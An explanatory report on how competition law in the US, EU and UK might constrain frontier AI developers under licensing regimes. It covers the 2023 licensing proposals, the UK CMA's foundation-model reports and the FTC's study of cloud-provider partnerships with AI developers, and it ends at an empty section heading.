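# Competition law as a check on licensed frontier AI developers

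## Competition law and the licensing of frontier AI

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restrains firms from gaining or using market power at the expense of customers and rivals. It covers mergers, agreements between competitors and the conduct of firms that already dominate a market. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading developers. Because such models could help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons, some researchers, lawmakers and company heads have proposed requiring a government licence to build or release one.

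A licensing rule would keep out careless developers, but also some competitors. Licensed developers, the firms with government permission to build or release frontier AI, would face fewer rivals, so they could charge more, improve their products more slowly or favour some customers over others. Competition law usually addresses such behaviour, but legislators wrote most of it for markets that new firms can enter.

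As of early December 2026, no government appears to require a licence to develop frontier AI. Governments have imposed narrower limits, chiefly on release and export.

### The three legal tools

Merger control is the power to review and block deals that give one firm control of, or influence over, another. The main US provision is Section 7 of the Clayton Act. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal enforcers, it prohibits deals whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Section 7 can apply to the purchase of a minority stake. A 1976 amendment requires companies planning large deals to notify the government in advance. The European Commission can review a deal under the EU Merger Regulation only if the buyer gains control, meaning decisive influence over the target. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority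 (CMA) can review deals at a lower threshold, "material influence", which is the ability to influence a firm's policy materially.

These thresholds matter because the big cloud providers, which rent out computing power, have tied themselves to AI developers mainly through partnerships. A partnership combines an investment with supply, revenue-sharing or technology rights, without an outright purchase. Deals between a supplier and its customer can also lead to what the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* describes as foreclosure, in which the merged firm raises its rivals' costs or refuses to deal with them. The merged firm may also see its rivals' sensitive information. *Antitrust Law* notes that US legal standards for such mergers are not firmly settled.

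The rules on agreements forbid competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or otherwise agree not to compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every agreement "in restraint of trade", but according to an older FTC guide, the Supreme Court long ago read this to mean only unreasonable restraints. Courts almost always treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal and weigh the others case by case. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty and Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 work in a similar way, with an exception for agreements whose benefits reach consumers. Joint safety work is neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal under these rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from joint safety research, and it cites Anthropic's request for clarity. One proposed solution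 is an antitrust exemption, a rule that shields conduct from competition law.

The three systems differ most in how they treat dominant firms. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a firm to gain or keep monopoly power by excluding rivals. It does not forbid having a monopoly or charging a monopoly price. Article 102 of the EU treaty and Chapter II of the UK Act forbid the abuse of dominance, which can include charging unfair prices as well as excluding rivals. Since 2025, the UK's CMA has also been able to give a very large digital firm "strategic market status" and then set conduct rules for it without first proving an abuse.

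| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | Clayton Act, Section 7 | EU Merger Regulation | Enterprise Act 2002 |
| Agreements | Sherman Act, Section 1 | Treaty Article 101 | Competition Act 1998, Chapter I |
| Dominant firms | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Treaty Article 102 | Competition Act 1998, Chapter II |
| Main public enforcers | FTC, Justice Department | European Commission | CMA |

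The FTC also enforces its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and reaches slightly further than the Sherman Act. State attorneys general can sue too, and businesses and individuals bring most US antitrust suits, according to the FTC. Customers could therefore still sue a licensed developer that was on good terms with the federal government.

### Why the tools depend on entry

An entry barrier is anything that keeps new firms out of a market, such as cost, scarce inputs or a legal restriction. Competition lawyers usually treat the entry of new firms as the first remedy for market power and legal action as the second. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues on economic grounds that dominance has rarely been permanent, because new firms and technologies keep challenging the leaders, and that policymakers should therefore keep AI markets open to entry instead of suppressing innovation.

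The legal tests rest on the same assumption, that new firms can enter a market and restrain the incumbents. Under the *Merger Guidelines* of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, merging firms can defend a deal by showing that newcomers would arrive soon enough, and on a large enough scale, to undo the harm. When a cartel raises prices, outsiders have a reason to undercut it. A large market share is weak evidence of dominance if a newcomer could quickly take it away, so courts look for entry barriers before they find monopoly power.

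If the state forbids entry, merger control becomes easier to apply, at least at first, because two licensed developers that wanted to merge could hardly argue that new rivals would appear. Remedies become harder, though. Regulators often let a merger through on condition that the firms sell part of the business, but the buyer would need a licence, so the only eligible buyers might be the few remaining competitors.

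Licensing would leave the rules on agreements unchanged but give firms more to gain from breaking them. If only four developers held licenses, they could fix prices without an outsider undercutting them. They might even raise prices without an agreement, by each matching the others' increases. Customers would pay more, but the developers would not have violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement.

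Competition law's largest gap concerns dominance, and it is widest in the United States. A developer that lacks rivals because the government refused them licences has not excluded anyone. Lobbying for the restriction would generally not make it liable either, because the Supreme Court has protected genuine petitioning of the government from antitrust liability since a 1961 case on railways and truckers. European law gives regulators more options. They can challenge an unfair price without proving exclusion, although they must then decide what a fair price would be, and they seldom bring such cases. Article 106 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also limits what member states may do when they grant firms special or exclusive rights. The Sherman Act places no such limit on a licence that Congress itself creates.

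The effect of licensing on competition depends on how the government designs the licence. If any firm can get one by meeting a published safety standard, the licence works like an extra cost of entry, perhaps a heavy one. If the government issues only four licences, a fifth firm cannot enter, however much money or skill it has.

### Four kinds of limit

A licence to develop is the most restrictive kind, because a firm without one may not train a frontier model at all. Such licences are unusual, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, cites parallels. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and a US programme requires most holders of certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government and submit to inspection.

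If release requires approval, firms can train a model freely but cannot offer it to the public until a regulator clears it, as with new drugs. A newcomer awaiting approval can use its model internally but earns nothing from sales, while established firms keep selling models that have already been approved.

An export licence controls who abroad may receive a technology, but it can also affect competition at home when the technology is a service that anyone can reach online. When the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026, the public lost access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Such a control restricts one company's products, and rivals can pick up its customers.

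The remaining kind restricts access to selected customers. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of entities vetted by the federal government. The competitive harm falls mostly on customers, because a software company with early access gets a head start on one without it. The closest legal tool is the law on refusal to deal, which governs when a powerful firm must supply a rival or customer, but it fits poorly when the government helped decide who received the product.

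### The 2023 licensing proposals

Most of the licensing debate goes back to a few months in 2023. In May, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away", as quoted in Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress*. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval rules might work, records that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also told the Senate that a licensing regime was needed. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences conditional on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting, with a regulator that could audit applicants.

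Anderljung and colleagues argued in July 2023 that penalties punish a developer after the harm, whereas a licence can prevent it. They first considered a licence to deploy a model, then gave reasons why that might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers use models internally and test them on small groups, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never go on general sale and still have large effects. A development licence could therefore require security against theft and a risk assessment before training starts. They considered licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and thought that applying it to the models of 2023 could impose too great a burden.

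Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who both co-wrote the paper, returned to the subject with other colleagues in 2024. *From Principles to Rules* puts less emphasis on permission and more on what the duties should be, such as risk assessments and security measures, and how specifically regulators should define them.

Altman reversed his position. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, and Altman answered that it "would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). He still thought some policy was good but said he had become more afraid of it going too far. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that in June 2026 he lobbied Congress to fund more government testing of models and to reject any requirement for approval before release. This record fits poorly with the common suspicion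 that leading firms want licences as protection from rivals, since OpenAI would be among the likeliest firms to receive a licence and now argues against them. Protection from rivals is worth less to a firm if the same rule lets an official delay its next product.

### Fewer developers: the arguments

One security argument for limiting the number of developers is that each one adds to the risk of theft. If each developer has a chance *p* of having a dangerous model stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft among *n* developers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5%, an invented figure, the yearly risk is about 19% with four developers and 46% with twelve. Fewer developers are also easier to inspect, because few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. A regulator with a dozen such experts can watch four companies far more closely than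 forty.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted each developer to meet a standard, and they suggested subsidies to help smaller firms comply. They did not propose limiting the number of developers. To justify such a limit, one must also assume that an additional firm would be about as easy to steal from as the existing ones even after meeting the standard, and that the limit would cover enough of the world to matter. A US licence would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and RANE warned that even the American restrictions of June 2026 could hand Chinese rivals a victory.

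Supporters of licensing acknowledged the main objection from the start. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and that its designers should actively work against this. They also worried about capture, in which a regulator that depends on the industry for expertise comes to share its views. A milder form of incumbent advantage can arise without any licence, when some firms can't see the rules and so can hardly prepare for them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had previewed its rules for reviewing new models to selected technology companies, while smaller and open-source developers were largely absent.

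Critics also fear that the government might misuse its power to approve frontier AI. The James Madison Institute, an advocacy group, argues that an administration able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. In that case the state would be causing the harm to competition, and suing the favoured firm for benefiting would achieve little.

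### How much of this exists

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the Chinese public, and the James Madison Institute describes the result as a government veto over which products citizens can use. But these rules apply only to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it in-house.

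The EU regulates developers without licensing them. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report incidents, and these rules became enforceable in August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can order a model off the market, but a developer does not need its permission to begin. In Britain, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has rejected a national AI law, saying it could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, 2026). But in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Mandatory testing could become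 approval before release if models that failed were kept off the market.

The United States is hard to classify. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, sets up voluntary reviews of frontier models and expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. According to an analysis in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. The joint commitment that the White House and leading AI companies released in October is also voluntary, as Londono (2026) explains in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

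Others think the label "voluntary" is misleading. The Center for American Progress calls the system de facto licensing, and so does the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), whose author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. They have a point about release, since the government took two Anthropic models away from the public, and two weeks later OpenAI held back a launch at the government's request. However, neither step stopped anyone from training a model or fixed the number of firms that may compete. The US government already influences when a frontier model reaches customers and which customers get it first, but a market with a closed list of licensed developers is still hypothetical.

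## The UK regulator's reports on foundation models, 2023 and 2024

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has studied how the AI market might close to newcomers even without licensing. In May 2023 it opened a review of foundation models, its term for large models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The term is wider than frontier AI and covers models small enough to run on a phone.

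The CMA published *AI Foundation Models* in September 2023, after hearing from more than 70 developers, businesses, academics and other groups. It described good and bad ways the market could develop and declined to predict which would happen. In the good case, several independent firms would compete to build leading models, and newcomers could get what they needed to join them. In the bad case, only a handful of firms could build such models, and they might then keep them closed and impose unfair prices and terms.

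Competition depended heavily on technical questions that nobody could answer in 2023. Developers might run out of good public text and need private data, which large technology companies already hold. Models might have to keep growing. Customers might insist on the best model available, or they might find a modest one good enough for tasks such as sorting product reviews. If the best models had to be enormous and customers would accept nothing less, few firms could afford to compete.

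In *The shaky foundations of the UK's AI response*, Cowen, Yakhno and Russell found the report too indecisive and thought recent evidence already pointed more strongly towards monopoly. By April 2024 the CMA had moved closer to their view. According to a CMA press release, its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the regulator had started out curious and now had "real concerns".

### The supply chain and the 90 partnerships

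Training a foundation model takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel, running for days or weeks. Meta trained its 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,048 Nvidia chips for 21 days. Nvidia is the main supplier, although Google designs its own chips. Most developers rent their computing power from a cloud provider.

Developers also need data, skilled people and money. In 2023 the data came mostly from the public web, with smaller and more carefully chosen sets for later training. The CMA cited reports that OpenAI had offered researchers at Google pay packages worth up to $10 million a year. It also cited a consultancy's March 2023 estimate that a leading model cost $50 million to $90 million or more to create. That looks small compared with what the leading developers spend now.

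A developer can put the finished model into its own products, sell access to it over the internet or publish it for others to download. Cloud providers also run marketplaces for models. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, sells access to Amazon's own models and to models from Anthropic, Meta and others.

The same few companies are active at almost every stage. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and puts them into its search engine. Other companies use partnerships to cover the stages they lack. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) counted more than 90 partnerships since 2019. Each linked Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia with a firm that developed models, used them or supplied tools or data for them. Some gave a developer computing power, some gave a large company data, and others put a developer's models on a cloud provider's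 marketplace. Most did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more. Several of the six often backed the same start-up, as when Microsoft and Nvidia both joined a $1.3 billion funding round for Inflection.

The figure of 90 shows how widespread these ties were but is little evidence of control. The CMA worked from public information and counted any relationship that either firm called a partnership or collaboration. The figure therefore includes both Google's deal for access to Reddit's data and Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

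### Three ways the market could close

The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024) named three linked risks. All three start from the observation that AI threatens the established businesses of large technology companies that also control much of what AI developers need. Those companies therefore have a reason and the means to hold back competitors.

The CMA worried that firms controlling key inputs could restrict access to them. Suppose a start-up wants to build an AI search engine and rents computing power from a company that owns a search engine. That company could give the start-up less capacity or worse terms, which would protect its own search business and any model of its own. The CMA had the same worry about skilled staff. It cited Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's chief executive and other employees in March 2024 as part of a competition for talent that firms with less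 money might lose.

They could also use their control of the routes to customers. Microsoft was building its Copilot assistant, which ran partly on OpenAI's models, into Windows, Office and the Bing search engine. An office worker who finds an assistant already inside Word has little reason to look for another, even a better one. The advantage can grow if use of the assistant generates data that helps improve the next model. The CMA accepted that such integration can be useful to customers, so its concern was with firms that make alternatives hard to choose or connect.

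Partnerships could strengthen both kinds of control. Under their 2023 agreement, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and could use OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI got computing power it could hardly have bought alone, and Microsoft got a leading model to offer its existing customers. Rival cloud providers lost a large customer, and rival makers of office software faced a competitor with privileged access to one of the best models. The CMA said it would worry most about a partnership if one party already had power over an important input or a downstream market, the models were highly capable, and either party gained influence over what the other developed or sold.

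The CMA also admitted that its merger control powers did not cover some partnerships, and it suspected that some firms had designed them that way. It later tested five partnerships against the merger rules, and the results supported this worry.

The CMA added that some AI markets might tip towards one or a few providers even if nobody misbehaved. This could happen if more data kept producing better models, or if a service became more useful as more people joined it. The CMA did not claim that all AI products had these features.

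### Six principles and their legal force

The CMA proposed seven principles in 2023 and settled on six in April 2024, after merging "flexibility" into "choice".

| Principle | What the CMA wants |
|---|---|
| Access | Developers can get data, computing power, expertise and funding without undue restriction |
| Diversity | The market keeps a range of models, business models and ways to release them, including open models |
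| Choice | Businesses and consumers can decide how to use models and can switch between them |
| Fair dealing | Firms do not bundle products, favour their own services or otherwise shut out rivals |
| Transparency | Users and business customers learn enough about a model's risks and limits to choose well |
| Accountability | Developers and the firms that use their models take responsibility for what they control |

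The principles have no legal force. The CMA "urged" firms to follow them, and it cannot fine a firm for failing to keep the market diverse. Conduct that goes against the principles may still break the law. A dominant firm that ties two products together can violate the Competition Act, and a firm that misleads customers can violate consumer law. The access principle is harder to enforce, because a cloud provider that turns away an AI developer has usually broken no rule unless it is dominant, and even then the CMA must show an abuse.

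The principles also showed other authorities what the CMA was thinking. In July 2024 the CMA issued a joint statement on AI competition, also non-binding, with the European Commission, the US Justice Department and the FTC. JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024) described the statement as echoing the update.

### What the CMA wrote about regulation and open models

The CMA's three risks all come from companies, but its reports also warn briefly of risks from the state. In 2023 the CMA wrote that regulation would have an important role as AI developed and should be proportionate and targeted at identified risks. It warned that overly burdensome regulation could hold back competition and innovation, and at worst could lead to concentration and "become a significant barrier to entry in its own right".

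In its 2024 technical update, the CMA was more specific about which firms regulation could harm. It warned that rules "so burdensome that only larger firms can comply" would raise entry barriers for smaller firms and those with disruptive business models. It endorsed a House of Lords committee's recommendation that the government make market competition an explicit aim of its AI policy. It also thought well-targeted safety rules could help competition by giving customers more confidence in AI products.

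These passages are about the cost of compliance. They support an objection to expensive licences but do not address a cap on the number of developers.

Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, let a firm enter the market without paying to train a model from scratch. The 2023 report treated them as a possible check on closed models, even if open models never matched the best closed ones. The technical update called them "an important force for competition and innovation" and cited a Stanford count in which 52 of the models released since September 2023 were open and 21 were closed or limited. But the CMA noted that many of the most capable open models came from well-funded companies, which could stop releasing models openly. Mistral, a French developer, had released its first models openly in 2023 and then put newer ones under paid commercial licences. The CMA also repeated the FTC's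 concern that a firm might use openness to attract customers and then close its models once those customers depended on them.

The CMA acknowledged that openness could conflict with safety. In its 2023 report, it said that open models might be important for competition but were also more accessible to criminals, who could use them to make scams more convincing, and that regulation might be needed to find the right balance. In 2024 one developer told it that people can strip the safeguards from an open model and run it on their own machines, where nobody can monitor them. Another stakeholder replied that outsiders can examine an open model and report its faults. The CMA concluded that open and closed models both carried risks and that regulation should not disproportionately burden open ones. It did not say what should happen if a government decided that an open model was too dangerous to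 release.

### The powers the CMA gained in 2025

When the CMA published the 2024 papers, Parliament was still debating the bill that would let the CMA set rules for individual technology companies. The bill became law that May as the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and its digital markets powers took effect in January 2025.

The CMA can give a firm strategic market status only for a particular digital activity with a link to the UK, such as internet search. It must find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, looking at least five years ahead, and that the firm's position is strategically significant. A position can be significant because the firm is large, many other businesses rely on the activity, or the firm can extend its power into other markets or shape how others behave. The firm must also have an annual turnover above £25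 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. OpenAI's revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 was well below the worldwide threshold, although its rapid growth may since have changed that.

An investigation normally takes up to nine months, and a designation lasts five years. While a firm is designated, the CMA can impose conduct requirements on it, which must promote fair dealing, open choices or trust and transparency. These aims overlap with several of the AI principles, so a designation can make parts of those principles binding on one firm. A firm that breaches a requirement can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA can also order wider changes to a market after a further investigation.

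The CMA has used the power mainly on older products. It designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, after finding that Google handled more than 90% of UK searches. The designation covers AI Overviews, which are generated summaries above the search results, and AI Mode, a conversational version of search. It doesn't cover the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. This distinction is awkward because people can ask AI Mode and Gemini the same questions. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requirements that would let publishers keep their material out of AI Overviews and would make Google rank results fairly, including in its AI features.

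On 22 October 2025 the CMA designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, which cover operating systems, app stores and browsers. It thought AI was unlikely to remove either firm's market power within five years. The designation could matter a great deal to AI developers, because an assistant is much less useful if it can't read the screen or open other apps. So far the CMA has moved cautiously. In February 2026 it accepted commitments from both companies on matters such as app review instead of imposing formal requirements.

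Cloud computing is the market most relevant to the risk about inputs. In its 2024 update, the CMA promised that its inquiry into the sector would consider the effect of foundation models. The inquiry ended on 31 July 2025 and found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure. Customers found it hard to switch, partly because of technical differences and fees for moving data out. Microsoft also made some of its software more expensive to run on rival clouds. The inquiry recommended that the CMA investigate both companies for strategic market status.

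The CMA appears to have taken a different course in March 2026. It relied on voluntary changes by both companies to data-transfer fees and to how well their services work with others, and it chose to investigate Microsoft's business software, including Copilot, next. That investigation would address the CMA's own example of a firm using its existing products to steer customers towards its AI, but this course would leave the supply of computing power to AI developers without binding rules.

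Politics may explain some of this restraint. In January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, and it later told the regulator to give more weight to economic growth. A regulator that had to discipline licensed developers would probably face similar pressure, especially if ministers had chosen those developers.

### The forecasts and the market of late 2026

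The market has not tipped to a single provider. In April 2024 the CMA named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the developers of the leading models, and the same three lead today. They compete hard, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply. But the top group has barely changed in more than two years, which fits the CMA's concern about entry better than its hope for a stream of new challengers. The most notable newcomer, Elon Musk's xAI, built its own giant data centres with billions of dollars from investors, and an ordinary start-up could hardly do the same.

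*Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025), from Open Loop, a policy programme that Meta supports, reported that UK organisations further down the market also struggled to get computing power, data and skilled staff, and were unsure how the various regulations fitted together. Meta has an interest in lighter regulation, but the complaint about inputs matches what the CMA heard from others.

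The forecast about partnerships, at least in its simplest form, has proved the least accurate. Developers have become less dependent on a single backer. OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud deal with Amazon in November 2025, and Microsoft and Nvidia joined Amazon and Google as investors in Anthropic. Microsoft now offers Anthropic's models in Copilot alongside OpenAI's. Partnerships have become less exclusive, but the companies now have more interests in common, and it is hard to say whether customers are better off as a result.

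The CMA's warning about routes to customers looks the most accurate. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude rival general-purpose chatbots starting in January 2026, while its own assistant stayed. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change, and the European Commission opened an investigation. In January 2026 Apple and Google, the two companies the CMA had just designated in mobile platforms, agreed that the next version of Siri would be based on Google's Gemini models.

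The 2024 papers gave less attention to developers restricting access to their own models. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut its supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf could turn to other suppliers, but if only four firms held licences, a software company in its position would have at most three alternatives, any of which might also compete with it.

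Open models have done better than the CMA feared, though not in the way it expected. Meta, the main Western supplier in 2023, has grown more cautious about releasing its best models, while OpenAI published open models in August 2025. The strongest open models now come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best closed ones. For many tasks they give customers a cheap alternative, which limits what the leading developers can charge. A government that restricted frontier AI on security grounds would have reason to restrict these models early, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

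## The US study of Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic

The FTC read the contracts behind three of the largest partnerships, whereas the CMA had used public information to count more than 90. In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. A year later its technology staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which describes the contracts and the harm they might do but takes no position on whether anyone broke the law.

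The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency require a company to answer written questions about its business, conduct and relations with other companies, even if the agency suspects no violation. The FTC may publish what it learns but must protect trade secrets and confidential financial information, so the staff often wrote that "at least one partnership" had a certain term without naming the partnership.

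The agency had used this power before to study deals it had not reviewed in advance. In 2021 it reported on 616 acquisitions that five large technology companies had made without filing advance notice. The AI partnerships also went ahead without advance notice. A company generally doesn't have to notify the government when it buys non-voting shares, and a stake in a limited liability company, the form OpenAI's business then had, requires notice only if the buyer gains control. According to Fortune (2024), Microsoft did not report its OpenAI investment because the investment did not give it control. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, accused the large companies of designing their deals to avoid notification. She welcomed the study but warned that it was no substitute for enforcement.

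### What the contracts gave each side

By January 2025 the three investors had put more than $20 billion into the two developers. According to press reports and company statements, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

Each investor stood to gain if its developer did well. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had a claim on OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. More than one partnership also gave the investor a share of the developer's revenue, which, according to press reports, could include revenue from models the developer sold directly to its customers. Some of the companies thought the investor might eventually buy the developer outright, though others were less interested in an acquisition.

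The investors also gained some influence, but the extent varied. At least one contract gave the investor advance notice of important decisions, and one gave it a say on matters that the FTC blacked out in its report. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The UK's merger officials later considered whether such ties gave Microsoft control of OpenAI.

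Some terms limited what a developer could do with other companies. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its investor's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly, so it could not attract customers to its own service with newer or much better models.

In return, the developers got computing power on terms that few start-ups could obtain. Microsoft, for example, built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI. Some of the developers' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, although Google publicly offered about 56% off some chips to customers who committed for three years. The staff had no data on the discounts other large customers negotiated privately, so they could not tell how unusual the developers' prices were.

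The investors received technology as well as money. More than one contract gave the investor access to the developer's models or training methods, sometimes with the right to sell products based on them. At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company, which one participant described as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could continue the work alone.

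### One dollar through a partnership

The cloud commitments in these deals require the developer to spend money on its investor's cloud services, so the investment can return to the cloud provider as revenue. In the first Amazon deal, in 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which reportedly committed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years.

Suppose, for example, that a provider invests $1, the developer spends all of it on the provider's cloud, and supplying that computing costs the provider 60 cents. The provider has then paid 60 cents for a stake priced at $1, and its cloud business reports an extra $1 of sales. More generally, if the developer must spend a share *s* of the investment on the provider's cloud, and each dollar of computing costs the provider *c* to supply, the net cost of investing a dollar is 1 − *s*(1 − *c*). The provider gains less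 when chips are scarce, because it could have sold the same capacity to another customer.

Now suppose a rival cloud offers the developer the same computing for 80 cents. Such contracts commonly require payment whether or not the customer uses the capacity. If this one does, a developer that switched would pay the rival 80 cents on top of the $1 it already owes. The rival would have to give its computing away to win the business, so there is no longer any price competition for that dollar.

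The developer trains a model on the investor's computers and starts to sell it. The investor may take part of the revenue and offer the model on its own marketplace. By then the developer may have written much of its software for the investor's chips. When the developer needs more money, the investor already knows its finances and technical plans, and can ask for another commitment in exchange.

This commitment restricts a developer less when its computing budget is larger. A developer that has committed $1 but spends $10 on computing can still seek bids for the other $9.

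FTC staff called the arrangement "circular spending" and found evidence that it was deliberate. One company had publicly said that different teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, but internal documents suggested that more than one company saw the two as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. A provider also noted that it had little to lose, because it could resell the computers or use them itself if the developer ran out of money.

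### Three possible harms

Like the CMA, FTC staff worried that cloud providers might restrict access to computing power and engineers, in this case to favour a developer they partly owned. The documents show that capacity was scarce. One provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods. A provider also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding chips. Developers elsewhere reported waits of several months. But none of the published evidence shows a provider refusing capacity to a start-up in order to protect its partner. A cloud company short of chips would probably favour its largest customers even if it owned no part of them.

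The staff had less evidence about engineers. They quoted companies on how few people could train a leading model, and they pointed to several start-up leaders who had moved to large technology companies through deals outside the three partnerships.

The evidence on switching costs is stronger. The contracts contain spending commitments and exclusivity clauses, and some technical obstacles are easy to verify. Nvidia's and Amazon's programming software each work only with the company's own chips, so a developer that switches between them has to rewrite part of its code. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests the move was still under way 17 months later. But high switching costs do not prove that customers suffered. Anthropic was using both Amazon and Google, so at least one of the two developers could use each supplier as leverage in negotiating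 with the other.

The staff also worried about access to sensitive information. At least one investor saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers for its partner's direct sales. One internal document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. At least one provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. The developers had reason to worry because all three investors also built competing models. One provider wrote that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it, and another document mentioned the risk of investors "cloning" a partner's research.

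The FTC blacked out most of the names, so readers cannot tell which investor planned what. The documents also do not show that any investor used confidential information to take customers from its partner. Sharing information can be reasonable, because a cloud provider needs to know what its largest customer will require in order to build the right data centres.

Licensing would make the concern about information more serious. If the government allowed only four developers, an investor with access to one licensee's models, customers and plans would know a great deal about a quarter of the firms.

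### The commissioners' disagreement

All five commissioners voted to publish the report on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Andrew Ferguson, joined by the other Republican commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, approved the description of the contracts but rejected the section on possible harms (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

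Ferguson thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of large technology companies. He therefore concluded that the FTC should not rush to regulate AI, because rushing might kill the technology or push it abroad, but should make sure that the incumbents did not take control of the companies that threatened them. He valued the study because it gave Congress and the public facts from internal documents.

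He objected to the method behind the section on harms. The study had taken about a year and covered three partnerships between five companies, which he considered too little for broad conclusions about the industry or even about these deals. The staff themselves had written that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the scope of their report. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

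Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with him and added that the study left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft played significant roles in shaping AI products and markets. She suggested further work on free speech, specifically on whether contracts between cloud companies and developers might contain terms that restricted what the public could say or see, especially since some of the companies had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would build AI.

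Ferguson was right that the study could not show harm to competition, because the staff would have needed evidence from start-ups, rival cloud providers and customers, and they had sent orders only to the partners. His criticism applies more to the passage on computing power than to the one on switching costs, which rests largely on contract terms and known technical limits. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until that month, was less guarded than her staff, saying in the FTC press release that the report showed how such partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they needed.

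### The Microsoft investigation

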